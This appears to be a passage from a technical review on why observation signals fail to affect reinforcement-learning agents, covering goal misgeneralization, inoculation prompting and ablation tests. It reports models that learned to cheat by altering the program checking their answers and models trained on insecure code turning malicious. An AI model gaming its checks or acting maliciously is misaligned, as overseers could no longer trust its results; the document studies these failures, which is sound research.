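The human body also uses separate sensors for carbon dioxide and oxygen. According to *High-Altitude Illnesses*, sensors in the medulla, part of the brainstem, respond to carbon dioxide, while the carotid bodies in the neck respond to oxygen in the blood. Carbon dioxide affects breathing far more than oxygen does. *Respiratory drive* reports that breathing increases by an average of 2 to 3 litres of air per minute for each extra millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries.

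Breathing responds only weakly to oxygen until its pressure in the arteries falls to about 60 mmHg. *Intermittent hypoxia interventions for inducing ventilatory acclimatization to high altitude?* reports that below this pressure the response becomes much stronger and overrides the effect of carbon dioxide. Healthy people at sea level rarely reach that pressure. Even during maximum exercise, the lowest oxygen pressure cited in *Evaluating the Importance of the Carotid Chemoreceptors in Controlling Breathing during Exercise* is 75 mmHg, which is too high to stimulate breathing.

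In ordinary life, carbon dioxide is a good proxy for a shortage of oxygen, because the body produces carbon dioxide as it uses up oxygen. On a high mountain this proxy is misleading, because the air contains too little oxygen but carbon dioxide doesn't build up in the body, and heavier breathing lowers it.

The oxygen response works the first time someone climbs a high mountain, so it doesn't depend on earlier experience of thin air. It presumably evolved over many generations in which some individuals did run short of oxygen. *The human side of hypoxia-inducible factor* also describes an adjustment within a lifetime, in which breathing increases over several days at altitude as the body becomes more sensitive to low oxygen. This physiological change doesn't require the climber to learn anything, unlike recognising a headache as a reason to go back down. A robot that starts training with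 random weights has no inherited reflex unless its designer builds one in.

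## What the agent does when it reaches those states

When the parcel robot's motor first overheats, the heat flag becomes informative, but no reward has ever shaped the robot's response to it. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces such shifts to five parts of the interaction between agent and environment. For the parcel robot, the session might begin with a warm motor (the initial state), a technician might fit a different thermometer (the observation), the gearbox might slip (how the robot carries out its chosen actions), the parcels might get heavier (the dynamics) or repairs might become more expensive (the reward). No single method coped best with every kind of change in the paper's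 comparisons. But a longer session is enough to make the motor overheat, even if none of these five parts changes.

The robot may carry on as if the flag still read "cool". It may do something arbitrary, perhaps because the weights on the flag still have their random initial values. Or it may extend a pattern it learned elsewhere. Suppose a robot with a fine thermometer has learned to walk slightly more slowly at 40 °C than at 30 °C. It may slow down further at 80 °C, which is the correct response. If it has instead learned to walk slightly faster at 40 °C, because warm joints move more easily, it may walk faster still at 80 °C and ruin the motor.

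An agent that fails in a new state can look confused or purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used a small grid to test a way to tell these apart. The method compares how likely a path is for an agent heading for a particular square with how likely it is for a simple mechanism with no goal. After training with a fixed start and a fixed goal, one policy kept going to the original goal square when the researchers moved the goal, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. A policy that had only memorized the route behaved randomly when the researchers moved the start, and the method put that probability at 7%. Purposeful failures can do more harm because the agent still has all its skills and uses them to reach the wrong place.

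### CoinRun

The best-known experiments on this subject appeared in the same 2022 conference paper. CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels, in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw the screen and learned with PPO. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

In training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent could see the coin but didn't need to, because running to the right always led to it. In the tests, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

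The coin's image did vary in training, since the coin came into view only near the end of a level, but it never changed which action was best. The designer, not the agent, had excluded the states where the coin would have mattered, so exploration could not have helped.

The researchers also tested the agent's critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no detectable difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy going right and the critic giving high estimates near the wall.

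An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used an invisible coin as that baseline. Its agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin influenced them slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible.

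In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with another baseline, a simple program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. When coins were placed at random, the program succeeded in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid enemies, lava and getting stuck. The paper promotes their own company's method, which retrained an agent on the new levels after a person had chosen between two possible reward functions. That agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, so the ordinary agent missed at least some coins that were within reach.

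Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere.

Rare levels can still supply a large share of the states an agent visits, which may explain why 2% is enough. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of random levels. If 2% of levels are random, it misses the coin in about 0.8% of all levels and loses only about 0.08 of a possible 10 on average. But a level ends only when the agent gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. If a normal level takes 60 steps and every miss lasts until the time limit, the missed levels supply about 12% of all training steps. The agent would then spend a good part of its training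 standing at the right-hand wall without a reward.

### Mazes, keys and monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

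In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on position. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to get there. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the rewards didn't favour either. The preference for colour must have come from the network and the learning algorithm, just as starting values determine how a model divides its output between a constant input and a bias.

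An agent may even treat a signal as something to pursue. In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys it was holding. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having, whatever the display showed. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the display.

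Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that is closer to the parcel robot's short sessions. Their agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. In that time it often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields even though it could see that the monsters were gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes, presumably because it had often played on without monsters.

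In another of their examples, the agent ignored a signal about its own reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it observed the rewards it had just received. In training, its partner was often an expert that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it observed a penalty after each mistake, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. This is probably because penalties seldom came while it was following a partner in training, so it had never needed to treat them as a reason to stop.

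These experiments don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers designed most of them to produce a failure. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during any training run. For example, an assistant that learned to book restaurants before the Covid-19 pandemic had never needed to check whether there was a pandemic. Shah and colleagues would like an estimate of what fraction of these fixed features cause problems when they change.

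### An agent that counts its experience

The agents above were neural networks, whose behavior in a new state is hard to predict. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a simpler agent whose response can be calculated. It has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, someone asks an assistant to share a document, and the assistant can send it or withhold it. The agent observes both the "task stakes", set by the urgency of the request, and the "conduct stakes", set by the sensitivity of the document.

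The model follows a large population of copies of the agent. In each generation, humans reward the same action for every copy, and only the copies that took that action reproduce. If all copies always did the same thing, the population would die out the first time humans rewarded the other action. Brennan and colleagues prove that it grows fastest in the long run if the share of copies that choose the task equals the share of the time that humans reward it. The agent estimates this share separately for each situation by counting:

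share choosing the task = (α + k) / (α + β + n),

where n is how often the agent has met the situation and k is how often humans rewarded the task there. The numbers α and β represent the agent's prior, which determines what it does before it has any experience. If both are 1, half of the copies choose the task in a new situation. If α is 1 and β is 4, a fifth of them do.

The simulation covered 144 situations, with task stakes and conduct stakes each ranging from 0.25 to 3. When the conduct stakes were 2 or more, humans never rewarded the task, however urgent it was. After 20,000 generations, the agent had met each situation about 139 times. In situations with conduct stakes of 2 or more, it therefore chose the task with a probability of about 1/141, or 0.007, at every level of task stakes.

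The agent had no experience beyond 3. If it treats a more urgent request as a new situation, it goes back to its prior of 0.5 or 0.2, so it breaks a rule it had followed almost perfectly. It can instead pool the new situation with similar ones it has met. If it pools all 12 situations with conduct stakes of 2.5, it has about 1,668 cases in which humans never rewarded the task, and its estimate stays near 0.

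Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that gives the two kinds of stakes fixed weights. Even with the best weights for this environment, a request that is urgent enough outweighs the rule. The table compares the three agents when the conduct stakes are 2.5, with values calculated from their formulas using α = β = 1.

| How the agent decides | Task stakes 1 (familiar) | Task stakes 3 (familiar) | Task stakes 5 (new) |
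|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each situation separately | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Pools all situations with the same conduct stakes | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Weighs the stakes with fixed weights | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

Pooling works here because the rule in the simulation doesn't depend on urgency. If people wanted the assistant to share a sensitive document in a medical emergency, pooling would make it refuse. Pooling can also make an agent too permissive. Brennan and colleagues prove that an agent that averages its experience in this way never chooses the task more often than the highest of its prior and the reward frequencies it has met. This bound gives little protection once the agent has met situations where humans nearly always reward the task. For example, if it pools a forbidden request with 139 cases in which humans never rewarded the task and 139 in which they rewarded it 95%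 of the time, it chooses the task with a probability of (1 + 0 + 132) / (2 + 278), or about 0.48.

The parcel robot is worse off than the simulated assistant, which can ignore urgency and still be right. All the robot's experience comes from cool motors, where the fast gear was best, so if it pools a hot motor with those, it stays in the fast gear. It then ignores the temperature, which is what makes the new state different. To pool correctly, an agent has to know which differences matter, and it can't learn from training that a signal matters if the signal never mattered there.

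Pooling also affects how fast an agent corrects a mistake. Suppose humans always reward the task in the new situation. An agent that treats the situation as new increases its probability of choosing the task from 0.5 to 0.67 after a single reward. An agent that has pooled 1,668 contrary cases, and weights every case equally, needs 1,668 rewards before it chooses the task half the time. An agent that gives more weight to recent events adapts faster but forgets faster. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, seven contrary outcomes in a row are enough to reverse what it does, however much earlier experience it had.

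A neural network doesn't keep such counts. It pools situations implicitly, through shared weights, and the designer doesn't choose which situations it pools. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small networks, but they say those experiments don't establish that language models work the same way.

### When a message already has a meaning

Language models are an important exception. The parcel robot's network starts with random weights, but a language model is pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text before anyone trains it as an agent. A signal in words can therefore have a meaning for the agent even if that signal never varied in the agent's later training.

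Suppose a company trains a language model to fix software, and every observation includes a notice of the model's remaining computing budget. The training tasks are short, so the notice always reads "over 90% left". As with the heat flag in the cool room, the rewards give the model no reason to respond to changes in the notice. On a later, long task, the notice reads "2% left". The model has read many texts in which people who are short of time or money finish quickly and drop what isn't essential, so it may well do the same on its first attempt. There seems to be no published experiment on exactly this case, but there is good evidence that constant text can affect training because of what it already means to the model.

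The evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method that two groups introduced in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers translated into Spanish and written in capital letters. A model trained on these examples normally learns both to answer in Spanish and to use capitals. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

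The instruction was the same in every example, so it had no mutual information with anything in the training data. But the model could already follow it. With the instruction in place, the model already gave Spanish answers a high probability, so training had little left to correct. In the model with one weight and one bias, this is like starting with a weight of 1 on the constant input. The output is right from the start, so training changes nothing, and the output returns to 0 when the input is removed.

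Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the text was responsible. Models that learn to write insecure code often become malicious in unrelated conversations. An instruction that described the model as malicious prevented most of this, and so did one that said its code often contained subtle errors. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not have this effect, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols.

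They also gave new meanings to two short instructions. They first trained a smaller model to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the same one of these instructions in every example. "You are Bob" reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" did the same for capitals, but less well. The instructions varied only in the first stage of training, so their meanings came from that stage. A budget notice would get its meaning from pretraining in the same way.

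In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, worked much worse than relevant ones. Before training, they also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour. In four of their five comparisons, this predicted how well the instruction would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the wording could matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave".

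Both groups trained their models on examples of what to write, not by reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by changing the program that checked its answer. When every training prompt included a sentence that hinted at the loophole, two models learned to cheat almost every time. Without the sentence, they hardly ever cheated. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which inoculation prompting gave only partial protection in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic has used the method in training some Claude models, and that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to having a fixed prompt in training, whatever it says. One would expect this if a model ties some of what it learns to whatever text is always there.

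### Reacting to the words and missing the message

An agent that learned what an observation means in pretraining may still not respond to it sensibly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model to misbehave only when the prompt placed it in "quarantine". The model often misbehaved even when it was told it was not in quarantine, although how often varied widely between training runs. It had learned to react more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring an inoculation instruction after training, or using a close paraphrase, can bring back the behaviour the instruction was supposed to prevent. A model trained with a constant budget notice might likewise learn to react to the word "budget" and mostly ignore the number.

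*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by varying the prompt. Examples of unwanted behaviour keep the fixed instruction, while good examples get many other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and direct negations of the instruction. The model then has examples in which similar words should not produce the same response, and fewer prompts trigger the unwanted behaviour.

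Even a large language model can extend a pattern correctly to some new cases and wrongly to others. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before it gave the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example showed at least two questions before the answer.

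A language model can also start to respond to text that should make no difference. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. The researchers attached a label to every factual question, such as one that looked like a reference to a web index. Given the question, the label added no information about whether the model needed to search.

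After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of simple maths problems when they carried the same label, compared with 0.9% when they didn't. Before training, the label had made almost no difference. Accuracy was nearly the same with the label (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so checking only the answers would probably not have revealed the problem.

Unlike the heat flag in the cool room, the label varied in training, and it varied together with something that affected the reward. The model learned to rely on the label, though it was useless, because it always appeared where searching increased the reward. The robot had no reason to use the heat flag, even though it would have been useful. When the researchers used another label and weakened the link so that only 80% of the labelled questions were factual, the effect was still clear, but it almost disappeared at 70% and below.

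Needless tool use also depended on whether the model learned to use the tool successfully and on the label's existing meaning. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but it made little progress on the maths problems, and labels on those problems led to hardly any needless use of Python. Labels that looked like computer code increased needless searches on factual questions by at most 3.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They almost eliminated the needless searches by having another language model judge every use of a tool and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each use it judged unnecessary.

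A designer who varies the budget notice in training could run into the same problem. If difficult tasks always come with large budgets, the agent may learn to treat a large budget as a sign of difficulty. It might then spend hours on a simple task just because someone gave it plenty of time.

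## How to find out why an added signal changed nothing

A designer trains some parcel robots with the heat flag and some without, and they all earn about the same. The motor may never have been hot in training, but that is only one of six possible explanations:

1. The signal is noise, for example because of a loose wire.
2. It repeats what the agent already knows, perhaps from a thermometer on the same motor.
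3. It is informative, but the same action is best whatever it shows.
4. It varies, or matters, only in states the agent doesn't visit.
5. It could raise the reward, but training failed to exploit it.
6. It did raise the reward, but the comparison was too small to show it.

The designer should repair a broken flag and can remove a redundant one. But removing a working flag that was never triggered in training could ruin a motor later.

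In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained simulated robot arms to reach a target without hitting a ball. Telling the agent the ball's size gave no benefit, "likely because its size was not randomized during training". Size does matter when it changes, since agents trained with a ball of 2.5 cm radius hit a 10 cm ball in 6.6% of episodes, compared with 4.1% for agents trained with the larger one. But the size input may also have been redundant. The agent could observe the distance from each part of the arm to the ball, and if those distances are measured to the ball's surface, they may contain most of what it needs to know about size. Varying the ball's size in training, with and without the size input, would help to decide between these explanations.

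### Why final scores are not enough

In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs trained agents to fly a simulated spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. A point counts as inspected once it is in view and in sunlight. Every agent observed its own position and velocity. The researchers added three sensors in every combination: the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points.

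Ten agents were trained with PPO for 5 million steps for each of the eight combinations, and the final policies were tested over 100 episodes. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results. Success means inspecting all 99 points, and fuel use is the total change in velocity from the thrusters.

| Added sensors | Success | Points inspected | Total reward | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
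| None | 83% | 98.7 | 8.00 | 13.6 |
| Count | 4% | 90.1 | 3.26 | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 16% | 90.9 | 7.55 | 8.2 |
| Direction | 58% | 96.3 | 8.21 | 9.5 |
| Count and sun angle | 0% | 85.8 | 3.22 | 52.8 |
| Count and direction | 28% | 92.4 | 8.70 | 4.8 |
| Sun angle and direction | 71% | 98.3 | 9.32 | 3.2 |
| All three | 48% | 96.8 | 8.98 | 5.2 |

The agents with no added sensors succeeded most often, but those with the sun angle and the direction earned the most reward and used the least fuel. The difference in success comes from the agents without sensors inspecting only about half a point more on average, which added 0.05 to their reward, while the extra fuel they used reduced it by about 1. A designer comparing no sensors with all three would conclude from success that the sensors did harm, and from reward that they helped.

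The effect of a sensor also depends on which other sensors the agent has. The sun angle lowered the reward when it was the only added sensor, but raised it from 8.21 to 9.32 when the agent also had the direction. A designer who tested the sensors one at a time would have discarded the sun angle, which is part of the best pair.

Adding the count lowered the success rate in all four comparisons, and on its own it cut the reward from 8.00 to 3.26. An agent that ignored the count could still have earned 8.00, so the problem must be in the training, not in the information the count provides. The sensors generally sped up learning in the first million steps, but agents given some combinations that included the count had stopped improving by 2 million.

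The final scores don't show what went wrong. The fuel penalty may be a factor. It rose during training when agents inspected more than 90% of the points and fell when they inspected less than 80%, so agents with different sensors may have trained under different penalties.

A poor choice of learning algorithm can look like a problem with the observations, and someone who tries only that algorithm might go looking for a better sensor. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that designs the whole training set-up, including observations, rewards and algorithms. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and leave a room. Changing only the algorithm and its settings raised completion from 20% to 100%, while the observations, reward and exploration method stayed the same.

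### How large a comparison to run

The designer should first check that the comparison could have detected a useful effect. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) ran the same language-model agent three times on the same 12 science tasks, and its success rates were 42%, 92% and 58%.

Results also vary between training runs. On the steep shortcut, the flag can raise the robot's average reward by 0.046 per trip. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.05. If the designer does three runs with the flag and three without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.11 either side of the estimate, more than twice the gain itself. The designer would need about 20 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

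Jiang (2026), in *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy*, encountered this problem with a program that plays a tank-duel game. The program received a safety score for each possible movement, and one part of it added these scores directly to the policy's preferences. Shuffling the scores in that part changed the average win rate against one opponent by only 0.1 percentage points. But with three training runs of each kind, the interval ran from about −6.5 to +6.3 points, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial loss. Jiang warns that failing to detect a difference does not prove that two designs are equivalent.

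It helps to decide beforehand on the smallest gain worth having. If the whole interval lies below that gain, the designer can move on to the other explanations. Otherwise, they need more runs.

### Look at the signal before the agent

The next step is to plot the signal over the states the agent visited in training. The plot should show the values that reach the policy, after any clipping or rescaling, because these may be constant even when the sensor's readings vary.

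If the plot of the flag is constant, the sensor may be broken, or the motor may never have become hot enough to set the flag. The designer can find out which by warming the motor artificially and checking whether the flag changes.

In a simulator, the designer can also plot the motor's true temperature. If the motor never got hot in 1,000 independent sessions, the designer can be 95% confident that it gets hot in fewer than about 0.3% of such sessions. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions. Individual steps don't count as independent, because a motor that is cool now will almost certainly be cool a second later.

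If the signal does vary, the designer can measure how much it adds to the agent's other inputs. The appropriate measure is conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Z, Y),

where X is the quantity of interest, Y is the signal and Z is everything else the agent knows. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) concludes that criteria based on this measure are strictly preferable to those that consider each input alone.

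Measuring an input alone can overstate what it adds, as it does for the heat flag when the robot also has an exact thermometer. It can also understate it. If the motor is hot half the time and half the robots have flags wired backwards, the flag alone carries no information about the motor across all the robots, but the flag and the wiring type together carry the full 0.531 bits. Estimates of information from limited records tend to come out slightly above zero even when there is no relationship, so the designer should compare them with estimates from shuffled readings.

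*Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a test against the immediate reward misses variables that affect only later rewards. The weight of a parcel, for instance, may not change the reward for the current step, but it heats the motor, which can affect later rewards. The paper's method first looks for variables that predict the reward, then for variables that predict those variables, and so on.

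The designer should repeat the measurement on a wide range of states, including some with a hot motor. If the signal adds nothing there either, it is noise or redundant. If it adds something only in the wider range, the training states are probably the problem. A weak relationship in training is poor evidence about the wider range, because a narrow range of states can hide a relationship (restriction of range).

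A signal can add information without changing any decision. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish keeping all the information that helps prediction from keeping what good decisions need. In a simulator, the designer can test whether the signal affects decisions by copying a visited state many times, trying each action, and then letting the current policy continue. If the same action does best on average for every reading of the signal, the signal is no use to that policy in that state.

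### Edit the signal and watch the action

The designer can test whether a trained agent uses the signal by changing only the signal in a recorded agent state and comparing the agent's action probabilities before and after. If the robot's agent state holds the last four flag readings, the designer should change all four, since a robot may reasonably ignore one odd reading.

Jiang did this with the tank game. The program computed its safety scores by simulating each of nine movements for about a second. When the policy received the scores as ordinary inputs, its win rates against two opponents rose by 9.5 and 7.3 percentage points. In versions that also added the scores directly to the policy's preferences, switching off that addition changed only 4 to 6 of 9,216 chosen actions. The scores differed between movements in 41.9% of those states, so a constant signal can't explain the small effect.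 Jiang therefore recommends measuring separately whether a policy has access to a signal, whether the signal changes its decisions, and whether it improves the results.

Chittepu and colleagues tested a language model agent on science tasks and on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. The agent chose its actions based on a short list of fields, such as its location and what it was holding, that a program updated after every step. The researchers hid one group of fields at a time from the agent instead of changing their contents, and the program kept updating all the fields.

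On a task where the agent had to clean an object and put it away, hiding the flags that marked objects as already clean cut the success rate from 0.73 to 0.04. The agent found and picked up the object, then cleaned it repeatedly until it ran out of steps. Hiding the goal field had no measurable effect across eight kinds of task. The agent's instructions already stated the goal, so the field was redundant.

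How often a language model mentions an input in its reasoning is a poor guide to how much its performance depends on that input. In ALFWorld, fields about the target and goal made up 22.8% of all the fields the agent mentioned, more than any other group. Fields about its progress made up only 2.4%, but hiding them lowered success by 36 percentage points across the tasks that had them.

Hiding one input at a time can also mislead if another input contains the same information. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested six models on ALFWorld, where an agent usually receives a description of what it sees and a list of possible actions. The list includes "take bowl" only if there is a bowl to take, so it repeats the most important fact in the description. The table gives the results for the strongest model on games it had not trained on.

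| Change to the inputs | Games solved |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Blank descriptions | 74.6% |
| Misleading entries in the action list | 83.6% |
| Both | 23.9% |

Each input could largely replace the other, so a designer who removed only the descriptions would greatly underestimate how much the agent depends on finding out what is in front of it.

Chen and Chen also edited single steps in ways that changed which action was correct. They measured the agent's responsiveness as

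R = σ · [π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input)],

where π(A) is the probability of an action A whose correctness the edit changes. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. R is 1 if the agent follows the edit completely and 0 if it ignores it. As a control, they made edits that shouldn't matter, such as listing the same objects in a different order. These changed the strongest model's actions about as much as asking it the same question again did.

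One test replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." The agent should then have tried again, but the strongest model had a responsiveness of only 0.03. The message may not have mattered in training, just as the heat flag didn't matter in the cool room, so the low score doesn't show that the model can't understand the message.

The signal can matter elsewhere. Chen and Chen made a version of the game in which 30% of the agent's attempts to handle objects failed. A simple scripted player solved 33.6% of these games, and all of them once it repeated any action that produced the failure message. They acknowledge that agents may fail such tests because these events never occur in training. They propose retraining an agent on the altered games to find out whether it fails because it can't perceive the events or because it hasn't encountered them before.

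Editing tests only the finished agent, so it would also miss a signal that helped only during learning, as the flow observations did in Terpin and D'Andrea's water channel. And an agent may respond to an edit without having learned what the signal means. The response may come from the network's random initial weights, and probably does if several independently trained robots respond differently.

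### Visit the missing states, then retrain

The designer can start a session with the motor already hot. If the robot changes to the slow gear, it has a good response that the original comparison couldn't reveal. If it stays in the fast gear, it either never had a chance to learn that response or had the chance and failed.

To find out which, the designer can retrain robots with and without the flag, this time with hot motors included. If the robots with the flag now do better, the missing states were the problem. If they don't, the designer can spend a few minutes writing a rule that changes down at every "hot" reading, as a check like the scripted player in ALFWorld. If the rule earns more reward than the trained robots, the flag is useful and the robots haven't learned to use it.

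The flag's usefulness depends on how often the motor is hot in the new training. With the two gears, a single flag reading is valuable if the motor is hot in 5% of steps but useless if it is hot in half of them. A designer who made the motor hot half the time, to be thorough, could see no benefit and wrongly blame the flag.

The table applies the procedure to five robots for which the flag made no difference. The last column shows the most the flag could add if the designer retrained each robot with the motor hot in 5% of steps.

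| Why the flag made no difference | Flag reads "hot" | Information it adds | Best gear after "hot" / "cool" | Possible gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag is broken and reads "hot" at random; motor hot in 5% of steps | 10% | 0 bits | fast / fast | 0 |
| Motor is never hot | 10% | 0 bits | fast / fast | 0.169 |
| Robot also has an exact thermometer; motor hot in 5% of steps | 14% | 0 bits | depends only on the thermometer | 0 |
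| Motor is hot half the time | 50% | 0.531 bits | slow / slow | 0.169 |
| Training failed; motor hot in 5% of steps | 14% | 0.115 bits | slow / fast | 0.169 |

In the first two rows, the flag looks the same in the training records, and editing it might well give the same result too. Analyzing the flag's readings from training can't distinguish a broken flag from a working one that was never triggered, so the designer has to heat a motor and check whether the flag changes.

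### When the form of the input is the problem

Sometimes an agent learns little from a signal that is informative, varies in training and should change its decisions, and the form of the input may be the reason. *Beyond Information Sufficiency* (Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger, 2026) compares agents trained to reach for targets with a robot arm, using either of two sets of nine numbers that were equivalent in theory. One set was based on the arm's joints, and the other on positions in space. When the agent controlled the arm by choosing a velocity in space, the success rate was more than 60 percentage points higher with the spatial numbers. Agents trained on those numbers also worked on the physical arm without further training.

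Weihing and Eivazi similarly found that agents controlling an arm learned slowly when they weren't given the position of its tip. They stopped 2 to 4 cm from the target, compared with 0.5 cm when they had the position. A deeper network didn't solve the problem. The tip's position follows from the joint angles, so it adds no information for an agent that observes the angles. Removing every input that added no information would therefore have removed a useful one.

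Training statistics may not reveal a problem with a signal's scale. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares agents that learned by imitation from inputs that differed only in scale. Their training and validation errors were almost identical, but their task performance differed considerably, even with practically unlimited data. A designer should therefore try a signal in other units or coordinates, and with another learning algorithm, before giving up on it.

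### Programs that select observations

*Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) describes a program that chooses observations automatically. It starts with basic sensors, adds a group of new ones, trains briefly and keeps the group if the results improve. Kim and Ha tested it on four simulated tasks, three of which involved walking, running or hopping. The program chose contact flags, which indicate whether a foot is touching the ground, in only three of ten runs for a two-legged walker and in none for a hopping robot, although engineers often consider them essential for walking robots.

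To remove unnecessary inputs, Kim and Ha train a policy while randomly hiding some of its inputs, then replace each input in turn with random values and see whether the score falls. The result can depend on how often inputs were hidden during training. When they hid inputs 10% of the time, randomizing a hopping robot's horizontal position raised its score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the input seemed harmful. When they hid inputs only 1% of the time, randomizing the same input lowered the score from 2,685 to 983, so it seemed essential.

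The test replaces each input with random values from the range that input covered in training. For an exact heat flag in the cool room, that range contains only "cool". Replacing "cool" with "cool" would not change the score, so by this test the flag should be removed.

*Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019) describes a program that searches its records for an observation that seems to cover two different situations, then asks a human designer for a way to tell them apart. For example, a tutoring program might treat all students who solved a problem alike, although the frustrated ones need a different exercise next. The program asks for a new distinction only if it estimates that the distinction would both raise the reward and change the policy, so it should pass over information that affects no decision. In a simulated task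 with a car on a hill, the program began with two observations and found the best policy after three additions. A simulated designer answered its requests, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people.

Jin and colleagues' newer program avoids the common mistake of discarding observations that failed in one combination. It can test them again with a different reward or algorithm. But all three methods evaluate observations using experience or test scores from the environment they are given. If the motor never gets hot in that environment, those results provide no basis for choosing a heat flag.

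## Ways to make the signal count

Suppose the designer has found that the heat flag made no difference because the motor never got hot in training. If the motor will never get hot in use either, the robot doesn't need the flag. If it might, the designer has to train the robot to respond to the flag or program a response by hand.

### When to leave the signal out

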